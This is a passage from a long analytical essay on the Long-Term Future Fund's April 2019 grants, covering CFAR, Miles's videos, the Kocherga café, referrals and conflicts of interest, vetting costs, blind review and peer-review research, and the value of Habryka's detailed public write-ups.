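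Commenters asked why the grant to CFAR was so large and had no conditions, and one wanted the fund to insist on a smaller staff. Habryka answered that a funder often doesn't know why an organisation is hard to change. He added that conditions can also turn the funder and the organisation into opponents, with the organisation doing the minimum needed to get the money and becoming less open about its problems. He planned to talk to most of CFAR's staff over the following weeks. He would then propose changes as a condition of further money, decide that the fund should give no more, or accept CFAR's plans as they were.

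Paying to keep an organisation running while you investigate it can be sensible, especially when closing it would be hard to reverse. But donors needed to know what the investigation found, and whether the manager was independent enough to act on it. LessWrong received operational support from CFAR, which technically made Habryka a CFAR employee. He disclosed this in an edit to the announcement, and said he felt no pressure to avoid criticising CFAR, though he was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals. His long list of doubts makes this believable, but it doesn't show that a manager with no connection to CFAR would have recommended the same amount.

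The managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR in the August round, though the fund never paid it. When later asked how the fund's managers handled conflicts of interest, Habryka said CEA was drafting a stricter policy on managers who recommended grants to their own organisations or closely related ones.

### Videos and a Moscow café

Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and a donor could look at his earlier work in an evening. The videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and his videos for Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science, often had more than 100,000. Habryka liked that Miles presented alignment as a set of technical problems, kept it out of politics and checked with researchers which ideas needed better explanations.

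One commenter thought that the managers or MIRI could make such videos quickly for much less money. Others answered that writing a good script and explaining difficult ideas on camera are rare skills, and that Miles already had an audience. One of them thought $39,000 was very cheap for a year of his work. View counts don't measure how many viewers went on to do research, which was one of the aims. But donors could judge whether the explanations were clear and accurate, so this grant came much closer to Morgan's standard than most.

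The $50,000 for Moscow went to the team behind Kocherga, an "anti-café" where customers pay for their time instead of drinks. Kocherga held events on rationality for about 100 people a week. The team wanted to hire two more people, improve its workshops and build a website for organising meetings. Habryka described Kocherga as financially self-sustaining, and its own write-up suggested that it had largely supported itself for four years. However, the team said in its application that it had to cover its current expenses somehow until it became profitable, and Habryka didn't explain the difference.

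He hoped the grant would help talented people and ideas from Russia reach the English-speaking groups where he expected most progress. He wasn't aware of any major insights or unusually talented people from Kocherga, though he thought the language barrier probably explained much of this. He also worried that the group would care less about careful thinking as it came to identify more with effective altruism.

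Commenters hardly mentioned the café, although it received nearly twice as much as the books and Habryka had doubts about both. The size of a grant clearly didn't determine how much readers objected to it. A community centre is a more familiar thing for a charity to support than Harry Potter fan fiction.

### Who paid for the books and for Lee's work

CEA paid $48,000 less than the managers recommended in April. The difference was $28,000 for the books and $20,000 for Lee. EA Funds lists both as grants that CEA did not approve, but gives a different reason for each.

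Lee's request didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, so CEA turned it down. She submitted a revised version in the next round, and the managers recommended it again. This time CEA refused because it thought the grant was outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor then paid for it.

CEA never rejected the books. It was still deciding when a private donor offered to fund them, so the fund didn't have to.

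CEA's reasons therefore don't show whether either project was a good idea. But its second refusal of Lee's grant did support the view of commenters who thought that some of these projects belonged elsewhere. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's November announcement that the managers had been busy with, among other things, a discussion of the fund's scope.

Private funding addresses part of Morgan's objection. People who find an unusual project convincing can pay for it themselves, and donations from people who want stronger public evidence can go elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the managers later referred two grants, totaling $120,000, to private funders. But a private donor doesn't have to explain a decision to anyone, and an applicant whom the managers don't recommend may never hear of such a donor.

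### Whether strangeness is evidence

Near the end of the discussion, an anonymous commenter listed several of the grants in a way that made them sound absurd, including hardback fan fiction and "unsuccessful" videos. Another commenter called this rude but saw a serious argument in it, that the managers should be very sure of their own reasoning before they fund a project that looks absurd from the outside. The second commenter thought the managers did have strong reasons for funding the books, but that it was still worth noticing how unorthodox the grant was.

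Habryka replied that taking an outside view means looking at how similar projects usually turn out, not judging whether a project seems weird. The commenter had given no evidence, for instance, that Miles's videos were unsuccessful. Habryka thought weirdness predicted impact poorly in either direction, and that how weird a project seemed depended heavily on wording. He also believed that seeming weirdness was the best predictor of whether any major funder in the movement would support a project, and that this did a great deal of harm.

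The same person replied that the sense that something is weird protects people from cults and manipulators when they can't say exactly what is wrong. The best projects will often be strange, so a funder sometimes has to ignore this feeling, but it is still useful. The person added that many of the movement's institutions were trying to gain influence by becoming respectable, and that when their members appealed to the outside view, they sometimes meant that a strange project threatened this strategy.

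These are different arguments. A strange project can harm the movement's reputation even if it works perfectly, so the risk of that harm isn't evidence that the project will fail. Strangeness predicts failure only if it is more common among bad projects than good ones. Suppose that ten of 100 applications are excellent and that four of those ten seem strange. If 36 of the other 90 also seem strange, a strange application has a 10 per cent chance of being excellent, the same as an ordinary one, and Habryka is right. If 72 of the other 90 seem strange, a strange application has only about a 5 per cent chance, against 25 per cent for an ordinary one. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how common strangeness was in either group.

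A manager who has studied a project should usually trust what he has learned about it over how odd it seems. The books are a harder case, because much of what Habryka knew about their effects came from people who loved them. When most of the evidence comes from enthusiasts, an outsider's surprise is a good reason to look for readers who were unimpressed.

### Which objections apply to alignment research

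The commenter who estimated how many grants only the fund would have made also counted four grants, worth $138,000 in total, that had drawn repeated criticism. They were the books, $70,000 to expand the forecasting site Metaculus, and two others worth $40,000 together, apparently Flexman's and Lee's. None was for technical alignment research. Another commenter was sceptical of Kunapuli's $30,000, but also wanted less emphasis on AI risk and more on "actual charity". That objection is mainly a disagreement with the fund's purpose, which explicitly included work on AI risk.

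Several of the other objections apply only to community grants. Objections about cheaper books, the reputation of fan fiction and the care of minors don't apply to Srinivasan's attempt to prove what an AI system can think about. Research of this kind also did not belong in the EA Meta Fund.

Morgan's demand for public evidence applies to conceptual research, and applying it would have changed the April round considerably. Most of that round's money for technical research went to Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, and donors had little basis for judging them beyond Zhu's opinion. Zhu gave good reasons to want the kind of proof Srinivasan was looking for, which is a start on the published reasoning Morgan asked for, but he gave much less reason to think that Srinivasan could find one.

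By this standard, the books had a better public case than Girardo's research. Habryka thought his explanation of the book grant was among the three longest he had written for the round, and readers understood it well enough to criticize it. The explanation of Girardo's grant was a few sentences long and drew no comparable criticism. The commenter who objected to Lee's grant even cited many of Zhu's grantees as promising new people worth supporting. Readers probably found it easier to form an opinion about Harry Potter than about type theory, so the grants that most needed outside criticism got less of it.

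Conceptual researchers can't meet the demand the way a café or a book project can, because they have no attendance figures or readers to survey. But they can publish drafts and answer objections, as Wentworth did later that year, and the experts who vouch for them can give their reasons under their own names. Morgan's request for a clear warning applies to conceptual research unchanged. A newcomer whose donation paid for a year of Girardo's work was taking at least as large a risk as one who paid for the novels, and was less likely to realise it.

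## Personal referrals, blind review and academic peer review

Much of the evidence that donors couldn't check was someone's opinion of the applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers often knew applicants, or knew people who did, and they gave this a lot of weight. A commenter on the April 2019 grant announcement wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant.

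### How much a referral counted

Habryka replied that he had never interacted directly with the grantees in about 6 of the 14 grants he had written up. The announcement has 15 explanations under his name, so his count was rough. But he said that second-hand connections mattered a lot, and that the large majority of applicants had one to somebody on the team. He also looked for good judgement in public discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where strangers could show it too.

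Habryka gave the example of an applicant whom the economist Tyler Cowen had recommended. Habryka had dealt with Cowen directly only once, by email around 2015, but he thought well of Cowen's writing and of Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme. The referral counted in the applicant's favour, though Habryka discounted it somewhat because he didn't know how readily Cowen recommended people.

Another commenter supposed that grantmakers got to know people at parties, which would favor applicants who lived somewhere expensive. Habryka said he hardly went to parties and found them exhausting. He knew people from working on problems with them, and he learned more from a few hours of that than from an interview, in which the applicant tries to seem competent and he tries to see past it. For the same reason, he said, work tests predict job performance much better than interviews. But an outsider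 rarely gets the chance to work with a grantmaker. A short paid work test would have given strangers something closer to that chance, and by Habryka's reasoning it would have been better evidence than an interview.

Several referrals can also be worth little more than one. If half of all applicants are good, and each referee praises 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the weak ones, one favourable referral raises the chance that an applicant is good from 50 to 67 per cent. Three raise it to 89 per cent if the referees formed their opinions separately. If two of them are only repeating what they heard from the third, the chance stays at 67 per cent.

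Funders in a small community who rely on each other can easily count the same evidence twice. Habryka didn't assess Jacob L.'s forecasting platform in detail, because the Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had already investigated it. That saved time, but another funder that later treated the fund's grant as a sign of quality would be counting the same investigation twice.

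Informal reports could also hurt an applicant. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, asked for public feedback on its unsuccessful application. Habryka rejected it mainly because he thought the cause less important than others, but he also mentioned relatively bad experiences with some of the team and said he had heard similar concerns from other people. David Denkenberger of ALLFED asked him to explain privately. An unnamed person's bad impression is much harder for an applicant to answer than a criticism of a budget or research plan.

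Habryka saw a version of this danger when commenters suggested stricter vetting of guests at the EA Hotel. He feared it would make people less willing to take risks, including criticising high-status people and institutions. He could accept a vetting process that reliably recognised good people even when they had recently made such criticisms or had a project fail, but he thought it would take too many resources to build. A fund that relies on referrals has the same problem, since the people whose opinions count most are often the ones an applicant might have criticised.

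### Housemates and business partners

Two of the April grants went to people with close personal ties to the manager who recommended them. Connor Flexman, who received $20,000, lived in the same group house as Habryka, the main person behind the grant. Anand Srinivasan, who received $30,000, had co-founded a software company with Zhu.

Habryka called his tie to Flexman a conflict of interest and said it was one reason he recommended the grant more hesitantly than most others. Zhu mentioned the company as part of Srinivasan's work history, without calling it a conflict. Neither said whether he had abstained from the vote. In August, Zhu disclosed potential conflicts for three of the four people he recommended. Stag Lynn was living with him, Alexander Siegenfeld had been a friend since they were undergraduates at MIT, and the founder of the note-taking program Roam was a friend and former housemate.

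The managers' rule was that anyone with a conflict of interest should abstain. Habryka later explained that the manager, or a colleague who suspected a conflict, described it in a comment on the shared spreadsheet, and the others then decided whether that manager should withdraw from voting. So far, they had always agreed with the manager's own view. Any manager could also veto a grant, and Habryka was confident that a colleague would do so if a manager had a strong conflict and there was no independent evidence for the grant.

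Abstaining removes one vote, but the manager can still find the applicant, argue for the grant and write the public explanation. The other managers also have to work with this person in the next round. Wennerås and Wold found signs of this problem in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), a study of 114 fellowship applications to Sweden's Medical Research Council. Applicants connected to a committee member received higher scores from the other members than their publications would predict, even though the connected member took no part in scoring them.

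But reviewers with connections to a field can also know more about it. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, were biased in favour of work in their own area but were also better at judging its quality. Overall, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a panel of complete outsiders might have chosen worse projects.

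Li studied intellectual closeness between reviewers and applicants. A reviewer who works on the same disease as an applicant has technical knowledge that other panel members lack, whereas a housemate mostly knows what the applicant is like. Zhu had worked with Srinivasan for years and had presumably seen him solve problems, so their connection was more like the kind that helped in Li's study. But Zhu had seen him run an engineering team, and the grant was for theoretical research.

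A second opinion from someone without the same tie would have taken little effort for either grant. The managers got one for Lynn in August, when Habryka added his own assessment to Zhu's. John Salvatier strongly recommended Flexman, but Salvatier wanted to work with him.

### The time it takes to check a stranger

When asked why he had rejected applications, Habryka first listed plans that seemed good but came from people the team didn't know, whom he couldn't assess without spending a lot of time he didn't have. He thought this probably explained why so many grants went to people the team had dealt with before.

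A commenter found this worrying and said EA Funds should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't already know. Habryka replied that when a plan takes real skill and the managers have only the application, somebody must interview the applicant, collect testimonials and study the case, which he estimated takes at least 5 more hours and often 10. He expected the average grant made without those checks to do more harm than good. Beckstead had refused to consider small projects for much the same reason.

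At 5 to 10 hours each, 100 applications would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Habryka said 250 to 500, which is correct if the managers screen out half the applications first. He then said the total could be halved because about 50 applications would probably have dropped out early, so he seems to have counted the same screening twice. His conclusion that the work needed about two full-time people for the month fits 250 to 500 hours.

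The cost of this work in the table is based on $85 an hour, which a commenter derived from Habryka's estimate of CEA's staff costs. The last column compares that cost with the $875,150 that EA Funds lists as paid in the round.

| Applicants checked | Extra hours | Full-time people for a month | Cost | Share of the money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 to 1,000 | 3 to 6 | $42,500 to $85,000 | 5 to 10% |
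| 50 | 250 to 500 | 1.5 to 3 | $21,250 to $42,500 | 2 to 5% |
| 25 | 125 to 250 | 0.7 to 1.5 | $10,625 to $21,250 | 1 to 2% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic, because somebody on the team had a connection to most of the applicants. Habryka was assuming an anonymous process in which every applicant is a stranger. If half of the 50 serious applications came from people nobody on the team knew, the extra work would take one person about a month.

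Another 250 to 500 hours would still have been a lot for volunteers. Habryka estimated that the round had already taken about 80 hours of the board's time, or 48 minutes per application if that was the total for the whole team, so the extra hours would have made it four to seven times as much work. He thought that requiring this commitment would make EA Funds' decisions worse, because nearly everyone with a record of good judgement in the field had another full-time job and hardly any of them were free to do it.

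Commenters suggested paying for the time needed to assess applications. One proposed spending about 5 per cent of the fund's money on staff, including a permanent secretariat to handle questions, remove unsuitable applications and get missing information from applicants. In the April round, 5 per cent was about $43,800, enough for 515 hours at $85 an hour. Another commenter thought it quite reasonable for two people to spend a month giving away nearly $1 million. If CEA couldn't find two people to do it, the commenter suggested, perhaps the job was badly paid or too little valued, and perhaps EA Funds shouldn't be distributing so much.

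Habryka liked the idea of hiring a part-time assistant to do interviews and background research. He wasn't sure who would manage this person or whether the benefit would justify the salary, but thought it was plausibly the right choice.

On these figures, hiring someone to do the checks makes financial sense. Ten hours at $85 an hour is $850, less than 3 per cent of a $30,000 grant. Checking 25 strangers would cost $21,250, which is worth spending if it replaces a single worthless $30,000 grant with a good one. An assistant can phone referees, ask for samples of work and write up what they learn, though the managers would still have to make the final judgement.

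### A shortage of people who can judge

The problem the commenters described extended well beyond this fund. One wrote that effective altruism was "vetting constrained", which was also the title of an EA Forum post. The argument was that the movement had money and people with projects, but too few people who could tell which projects deserved the money. Habryka largely agreed. Open Philanthropy had access to about $10 billion, and he thought there was broad agreement that finding more people to assess grants was among the movement's highest priorities.

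He didn't think giving less to EA Funds would help, because most other funders had even fewer assessors relative to the money they gave. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants of at least $100 million a year, or $5 million to $7 million per assessor, and that GiveWell had about ten for $20 million. He guessed that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had two for $5 million, though another commenter pointed out that it was barely two years old and had no settled rate yet.

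The fund also did fairly well on time spent per dollar. It paid out about $11,000 for each of the 80 hours, while CEA estimated in 2017 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave out about £20,000 per hour. These rough figures suggest that the fund considered each dollar more carefully than Open Philanthropy did, but a $30,000 grant still got much less time than a $2 million grant.

Habryka had also said that the fund could use more money. The two claims are compatible, because the managers had assessed some applications they couldn't afford to fund and lacked the time to assess others. More donations would have helped the first group, but an unknown applicant with a good plan needed someone with the time to assess it.

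### Judging proposals without names

The commenter who raised the problem suggested that the managers might judge proposals blind, on quality alone, if they didn't have time to vet applicants. Another possibility was a more structured, partly anonymous assessment based on past achievements and answers to set questions.

A strictly blind process would not require Habryka's 5 to 10 hours, which are for interviews and testimonials that it would exclude. Reading 100 proposals without names would take the managers little longer than reading them with names. The main disadvantage is that the managers would have less information. If Habryka had seen only Alex Turner's proposal, he would still have had his doubts about impact measures but would not have known about the working habits that won him over.

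Blind reading would also favour people who write good proposals. A reviewer can check the method and sample size of an established type of experiment. A proposal for conceptual research is more of a promise to think about a question, and the question can be excellent even if the applicant is unlikely to answer it.

Applicants' identities are also hard to hide. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes* (2021), Nakamura, Mann, Lindner and colleagues had reviewers score 1,200 NIH applications, both in their normal form and with identifying details removed. Some reviewers could still guess who had written the redacted applications. In the normal form, white applicants scored better than Black applicants. Removing the details cut this gap by about half by lowering white applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores stayed the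 same.

The result suggests that reputation or familiarity was raising some scores, as critics suspected it did at the fund. But the experiment compared racial groups and didn't measure the effect of knowing a reviewer. Alignment research was also a far smaller field than American medicine, and anyone who followed the AI Alignment Forum would have recognised John Wentworth's theory of abstraction without his name on it.

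A fund could hide applicants' names only in the first round. The managers would score anonymous summaries, choose perhaps 40 applications and then look at who had written them. Strangers with good plans would reach the second round, where the managers could still use what they knew about the applicants they knew personally. The managers would also learn how often they rated a friend's proposal lower when they didn't know who had written it.

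### Seth Baum's proposal for peer review

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), wanted more reviewers who knew the subject. GCRI had applied in April and received nothing. Habryka had read about six of its papers and gave GCRI a mildly positive recommendation. He found a paper on the probability of nuclear war useful, but thought some of the institute's broader papers mostly repeated existing ideas. He was also unenthusiastic about approaching policymakers at that stage and said policy was not his area.

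Baum replied that people who did no policy work were generally less comfortable with it than those who did. He thought it was an enormous burden for a few managers to understand every subject they might fund, and suggested a more decentralised process, possibly with peer review. He offered to review proposals himself and was confident that some of his colleagues would too. He also wanted a chance to answer questions before the decision. He disputed Habryka's view that GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers, and said the proposal could have dealt with this if he had known it would matter.

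Habryka pointed out that he was not the manager with the most policy expertise. He saw the published feedback as part of a continuing exchange, because applicants could respond and apply again within a few months. The chance to reapply helps an organisation that can wait, but a person who needs next month's rent may have taken another job by then.

Outside reviewers would have been most useful for the conceptual research grants. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of Zhu's three April grantees, but only after the grantees had received the money. Two short reviews beforehand, one by a researcher sympathetic to MIRI's approach and one by a sceptic, would have given the managers much more information for deciding whether to fund each applicant. Two three-hour reviews at $85 an hour would have cost about $510 per application.

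Reviewers with no stake in the decision are hard to find, because in a field this small the people who understand a proposal are likely to be the applicant's collaborators, rivals or friends. Baum and his colleagues might apply to the fund again. Peer review would have brought in more expertise and a wider range of opinions, but it wouldn't have removed the conflicts of interest.

Baum himself warned of a problem with peer review, citing research in which scientists thought interdisciplinary proposals did badly because reviewers favoured work from their own fields. He thought GCRI might suffer from the same bias.

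### Would academic reviewers have rejected this work?

The managers mentioned no academic review of any April application, and no academic panel is known to have considered the proposals of the thirteen people funded that year for alignment research or study. One possible defence of the grants is that academic reviewers would have rejected the research, so only an unconventional fund could support it. This may be true of some of the thirteen, but nobody tested it.

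Several of the grantees would probably have passed academic peer review. Turner and Siegenfeld were already doctoral students, so universities had judged them capable of research, and Turner planned to use the funded work in his thesis. Some grantees' alignment papers later passed peer review. Zhu wrote that Srinivasan worked on a machine learning method before leaving MIT, and that other people later published it independently as a top paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS). The method was separate from his alignment proposal, but its success suggests that he could have ideas academic reviewers liked.

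Eligibility was probably a greater obstacle than reviewers' taste. Large public funders such as the NIH mostly pay universities and other institutions, so a person working alone can't easily apply. The process is also slow and laborious. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and Graves, 2013) surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research funder and found that a new proposal took an average of 38 working days to prepare.

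That effort can be worthwhile for several years of laboratory funding, but not for $30,000. If 100 applicants had each spent 38 days on a proposal for the April round, they would have used about 17 years of work. At $30,000 a year, that time would have been worth over $500,000, more than half of what the fund paid out.

### How far reviewers agree

If one academic panel had rejected one of these proposals, another might have accepted it. Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in their scores or written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on its content.

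The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with each other. They might have agreed much more if some proposals had been hopeless. The fund's applications varied more in quality, and Habryka described some as barely relevant or impossible to understand. The managers could probably agree on those, so the study is more relevant to applications just above and just below the funding cutoff.

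An Australian study used a fuller range. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (2011), Graves, Barnett and Clarke took the scores that panel members had given 2,705 medical proposals and calculated how the results would change with the random variation in those scores. They found that:

- 9 per cent of the proposals would always have received money;
- 61 per cent would never have received any;
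- 29 per cent would have received it in some cases and not in others.

The funder had supported 620 proposals, or 23 per cent, and 59 per cent of these were in the group whose funding depended partly on luck. The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar success rate in April, when it recommended 23 grants from almost 100 applications. If its scores were equally noisy, about 14 of the 23 might have been rejected under slightly different scoring. The managers' discussions could have reduced the noise, or they could have produced agreement without improving the managers' judgement.

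### Whether scores predict results

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared review scores with the later results of more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications. These figures control for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

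In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this data that reviewers had placed in the top fifth. They reported that, within this group, the scores did little to distinguish more productive grants from less productive ones. Reviewers can recognise a weak proposal but are much less able to predict which strong ones will do best.

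Experienced panels had trouble picking the best projects from among good ones, even in established fields where applicants had long publication records. This is a problem for anyone who expects a few exceptional grants to produce most of the value. The fund's managers had less evidence about most applicants, so there is little reason to think they could pick the best more reliably. They could still have avoided bad grants, which is worth paying for.

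Citations are also a poor measure for this kind of grant. They measure how much other scientists used the work, and a conceptual researcher may publish one long post that matters to ten people. The NIH results are better evidence about the limits of reviewers in general than about how anyone should have scored Girardo or Wentworth.

### New ideas and work between fields

The argument that academics would reject alignment research depends partly on the assumption that reviewers dislike unfamiliar ideas, and there is experimental evidence that they do. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) ran a grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers. Across 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal, highly novel proposals received lower scores.

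They also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. This is the opposite of the favouritism that worried Baum, and it differs from Li's finding about the NIH. Experts may see more faults in work they know well, yet still prefer their own area when their panel is competing for a budget. An alignment researcher could therefore easily have reviewed an application to the fund more harshly than a general scientist would have.

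Work that crosses fields seems to have a harder time getting funded. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more fields a proposal combined, and the further apart they were, the lower its chance of success. The study could not rule out that such proposals were weaker on average, so this isn't proof of bias.

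Kunapuli's study of AI safety through evolution and Girardo's mixture of mathematics and neuroscience would probably have fared badly with reviewers who mark down novel work. But a low score from such reviewers doesn't show that a proposal is good, because they also reject weak proposals, and most strange proposals are weak in ordinary ways.

### Paying people instead of projects

Many of the fund's grants, including Turner's and Flexman's, were based on a judgment of the person. The best-known evidence for this kind of funding concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that chooses scientists and lets them decide what to study. In the period studied, it supported scientists for five years at a time and was fairly forgiving at the first renewal.

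Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with 393 similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants for specific projects. After their appointment, the investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. They also published 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations, and 35 per cent more that did worse than anything they had published before.

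Habryka hoped for this pattern of more large successes and more failures. But the scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the institute may have picked people who were about to do well anyway. Its investigators also received more money than most of their peers, which could explain part of the difference.

The investigators were already among the most accomplished biologists in the country, and a committee could judge them by years of published work. Most of the fund's alignment grantees had no comparable record. The length of support also differed greatly. A scientist with five secure years can spend two of them on an idea that fails. Someone with $30,000 has about a year, and must have something to show well before it ends to apply for more.

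## What publishing detailed reasons achieved and cost

Habryka's explanations of the April 2019 grants were unusually long and frank. One commenter found them more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, which built its reputation on publishing its reasoning. Several readers feared that Habryka would write less if the comments on his work stayed so harsh, and within a year he was writing much less.

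### Reasons, doubts and conditions

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April announcement, Habryka wrote that funders in the movement tended to give little feedback, either to the organisations they funded or to those they turned down. So he gave his real reasons, his biggest hesitations, and enough of his general thinking for readers to understand his later decisions. He told a critic that he also wanted to help donors decide whether to give. He thought they should know that he would keep arguing for early and odd-looking grants as long as he was on the team.

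Habryka's write-up on the forecasting site Metaculus shows what publishing detailed reasons made possible. Anthony Aguirre had asked for $150,000 to expand the site, and Habryka recommended $70,000. He worried that nobody worked on Metaculus full time and that it was competing with the Good Judgment Project, which had far more people and money. He could imagine strongly recommending the whole amount if Metaculus found a capable person to lead it full time.

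A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he quoted these doubts and revisited them. As far as he knew, Metaculus now had a full-time leader, Tamay Besiroglu. He had also used the site more and now thought it was better than its rival in some ways, such as letting people enter a whole range of probabilities. The managers gave it another $65,000, bringing the two grants to $135,000. Donors could compare the two write-ups to see which doubt had gone away and why.

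He was just as open about his doubts over Ozzie Gooen's forecasting software. He worried mainly that nobody would use it. One of his examples of a site that had struggled to find users was PredictionBook, built by the company of Matt Fallshaw, the fund's chair. Gooen's previous product had the same problem.

The conditions Habryka set for renewing grants were sometimes loose. Reviews of earlier AI Safety Camps suggested that personal conflicts had harmed many participants, and he wanted to talk to the organisers a fair bit more before recommending another grant. When the camp received more money in November, he reported that he had contacted more past participants and that their answers were quite positive overall. This was useful evidence about the camp, but he didn't say whether he had talked to the organisers.

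### The short write-ups in the same round

Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 explanations in April. Matt Wage wrote four, Alex Zhu three and Helen Toner one. According to the announcement, the explanations differed in length because some managers had more time than others.

Wage explained Shahar Avin's $40,000 grant for AI strategy research in 40 words. He said what the money was for, linked to a report by Avin as an example of good past work, and added that several people the managers trusted had recommended Avin. He wrote two sentences on a $26,250 biosecurity meeting, describing the event and mentioning that the managers had introduced its organiser to some experienced people, but gave no reason for funding it. In a paragraph on a careers workshop in AI governance, Toner gave a reason for funding it, that the field was immature and hard to enter, but mentioned no doubts.

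Wage's explanation of these grants gave no worries or predictions that a donor could check a year later, though the grants may have been as good as the ones Habryka explained at length. His explanation was also hard to question. A commenter asked why Ought should get $50,000 instead of $15,000 when, by the fund's own account, Ought lacked staff more than money. Habryka answered that he had been less involved in that grant than in almost any other and that Wage would have to explain it. He didn't know whether Wage had time to reply.

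### Feedback to applicants who got nothing

Habryka also told all the applicants he would give them public feedback if they asked for it under the announcement. He promised direct feedback to about seven whom he thought it would help most. When a commenter asked for a list of the applications that had narrowly missed out, he refused to publish names without permission, but suggested that future application forms could include a box for giving that permission.

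He emailed his feedback on the EA Hotel to its founder, Greg Colbourn, and published it with Colbourn's permission. One of his concerns was that the people behind the hotel had been too eager for newspaper coverage. He thought that reports of free lodging would attract people who didn't share the movement's aims, and that the first people to talk to journalists can shape how those journalists write about everyone else.

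Colbourn replied that he had never sought coverage. *The Economist* had approached the hotel while he was on holiday and published its article although he had asked for more time. A reporter from *The Times* booked a phone call, then turned up at the door with a photographer when the call was due. She told him the paper would write about the hotel anyway, so he let her in, hoping to influence the article. Since then he had turned down about 20 requests.

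Habryka added a note to his feedback saying he now thought his point was mostly false, although he still believed something had gone wrong. Colbourn added a statement to the hotel's website that it had never courted the media. One of Habryka's concerns about Colbourn had rested on a factual mistake, which Colbourn could correct only because Habryka had told him about the concern. Asking him before the decision would have been better still.

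They did not resolve another of Habryka's concerns, that the hotel had nobody who really wanted to run it. Colbourn agreed that he didn't want to run it long term, but said he couldn't begin hiring a manager because the hotel's funding was too uncertain.

#### Two organisations that disagreed

Seth Baum's exchange with Habryka about the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute changed less. Baum explained that its paper on nuclear war was aimed at policymakers partly because the sponsor wanted that audience, and he listed papers written for other readers. Habryka had already read two of them and thought one made a weak case that the same actions can serve present and distant generations. Baum thought that idea had held up well and cited similar later work by larger institutes.

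Baum did learn what would have impressed this manager. Habryka suggested a rough test of whether a paper would help the best people at places like MIRI and Open Philanthropy make better decisions. Baum answered that he would consider such work if somebody funded it, but nobody had. Another reader shared Habryka's criticism and found the institute's overviews less useful than a close study of the data would have been.

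David Denkenberger of ALLFED asked for money to study how people could get food, energy and communications if a solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a computer virus cut off electricity over a large area. His own model gave more than 95 per cent confidence that this work was more cost-effective than additional work on AI safety. Habryka objected that ALLFED seemed to assume food shortages were the most important path to lasting collapse, instead of first investigating what the paths were.

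Denkenberger responded with a simple calculation. Suppose the world has enough stored food to feed a tenth of its people for five years, until farming recovers. If everyone shares the food equally, it runs out in six months and everyone dies. A famine could therefore kill far more people than the food supply alone would suggest, but it would cause extinction only if hardly anyone managed to protect a store of food or find another source.

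Some of the feedback on ALLFED would have been better in private. Habryka thought its base in Alaska would make it hard to attract researchers, and cited conversations with a former employee, whom he named. Denkenberger answered that ALLFED also had a strong team in London and Oxford. But Habryka also mentioned bad experiences with some of the team, and Denkenberger was left to wonder in public whether some colleagues' communication style had caused them. Habryka had warned that he wrote this feedback faster, and with less reflection, than the rest.

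#### An applicant who changed his plans

Jeffrey Ladish asked the fund to pay for five months of research on whether a project to help civilisation recover from a collapse was feasible. He pointed out in his application that a negative answer would also be useful, because it could keep others from wasting their time.

Habryka was more hesitant than enthusiastic, but he listed the questions whose answers could change his mind. They included whether civilisation would collapse completely if a catastrophe killed fewer than 90 per cent of people, whether any disasters would kill more than 90 per cent but not everyone, and whether a civilisation that had recovered would be any more careful with dangerous technology than the present one.

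Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject. He thought several kinds of collapse were plausible in the next hundred years, but most would be temporary, with full recovery within decades or a couple of centuries. He also thought governments had the best chance of speeding up recovery, because even wealthy individuals lacked the necessary people and infrastructure. He didn't have the skills or resources for a project on that scale, so he decided to work on other global risks.

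Ladish had in effect done a shorter version of the study and found that the project wasn't for him. It's unclear how much Habryka's questions contributed to his decision. He answered them one by one, but attributed the decision to his research.

Other applicants had to wait for replies. One had asked for $12,375 to build a database of people working on existential risk and their projects. Habryka first said he would need a few days to reply, then apologised for the long delay, and finally planned to reply around the time of the next grant announcements. Meanwhile, another reader told the applicant about an existing related database.

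### What the detail achieved

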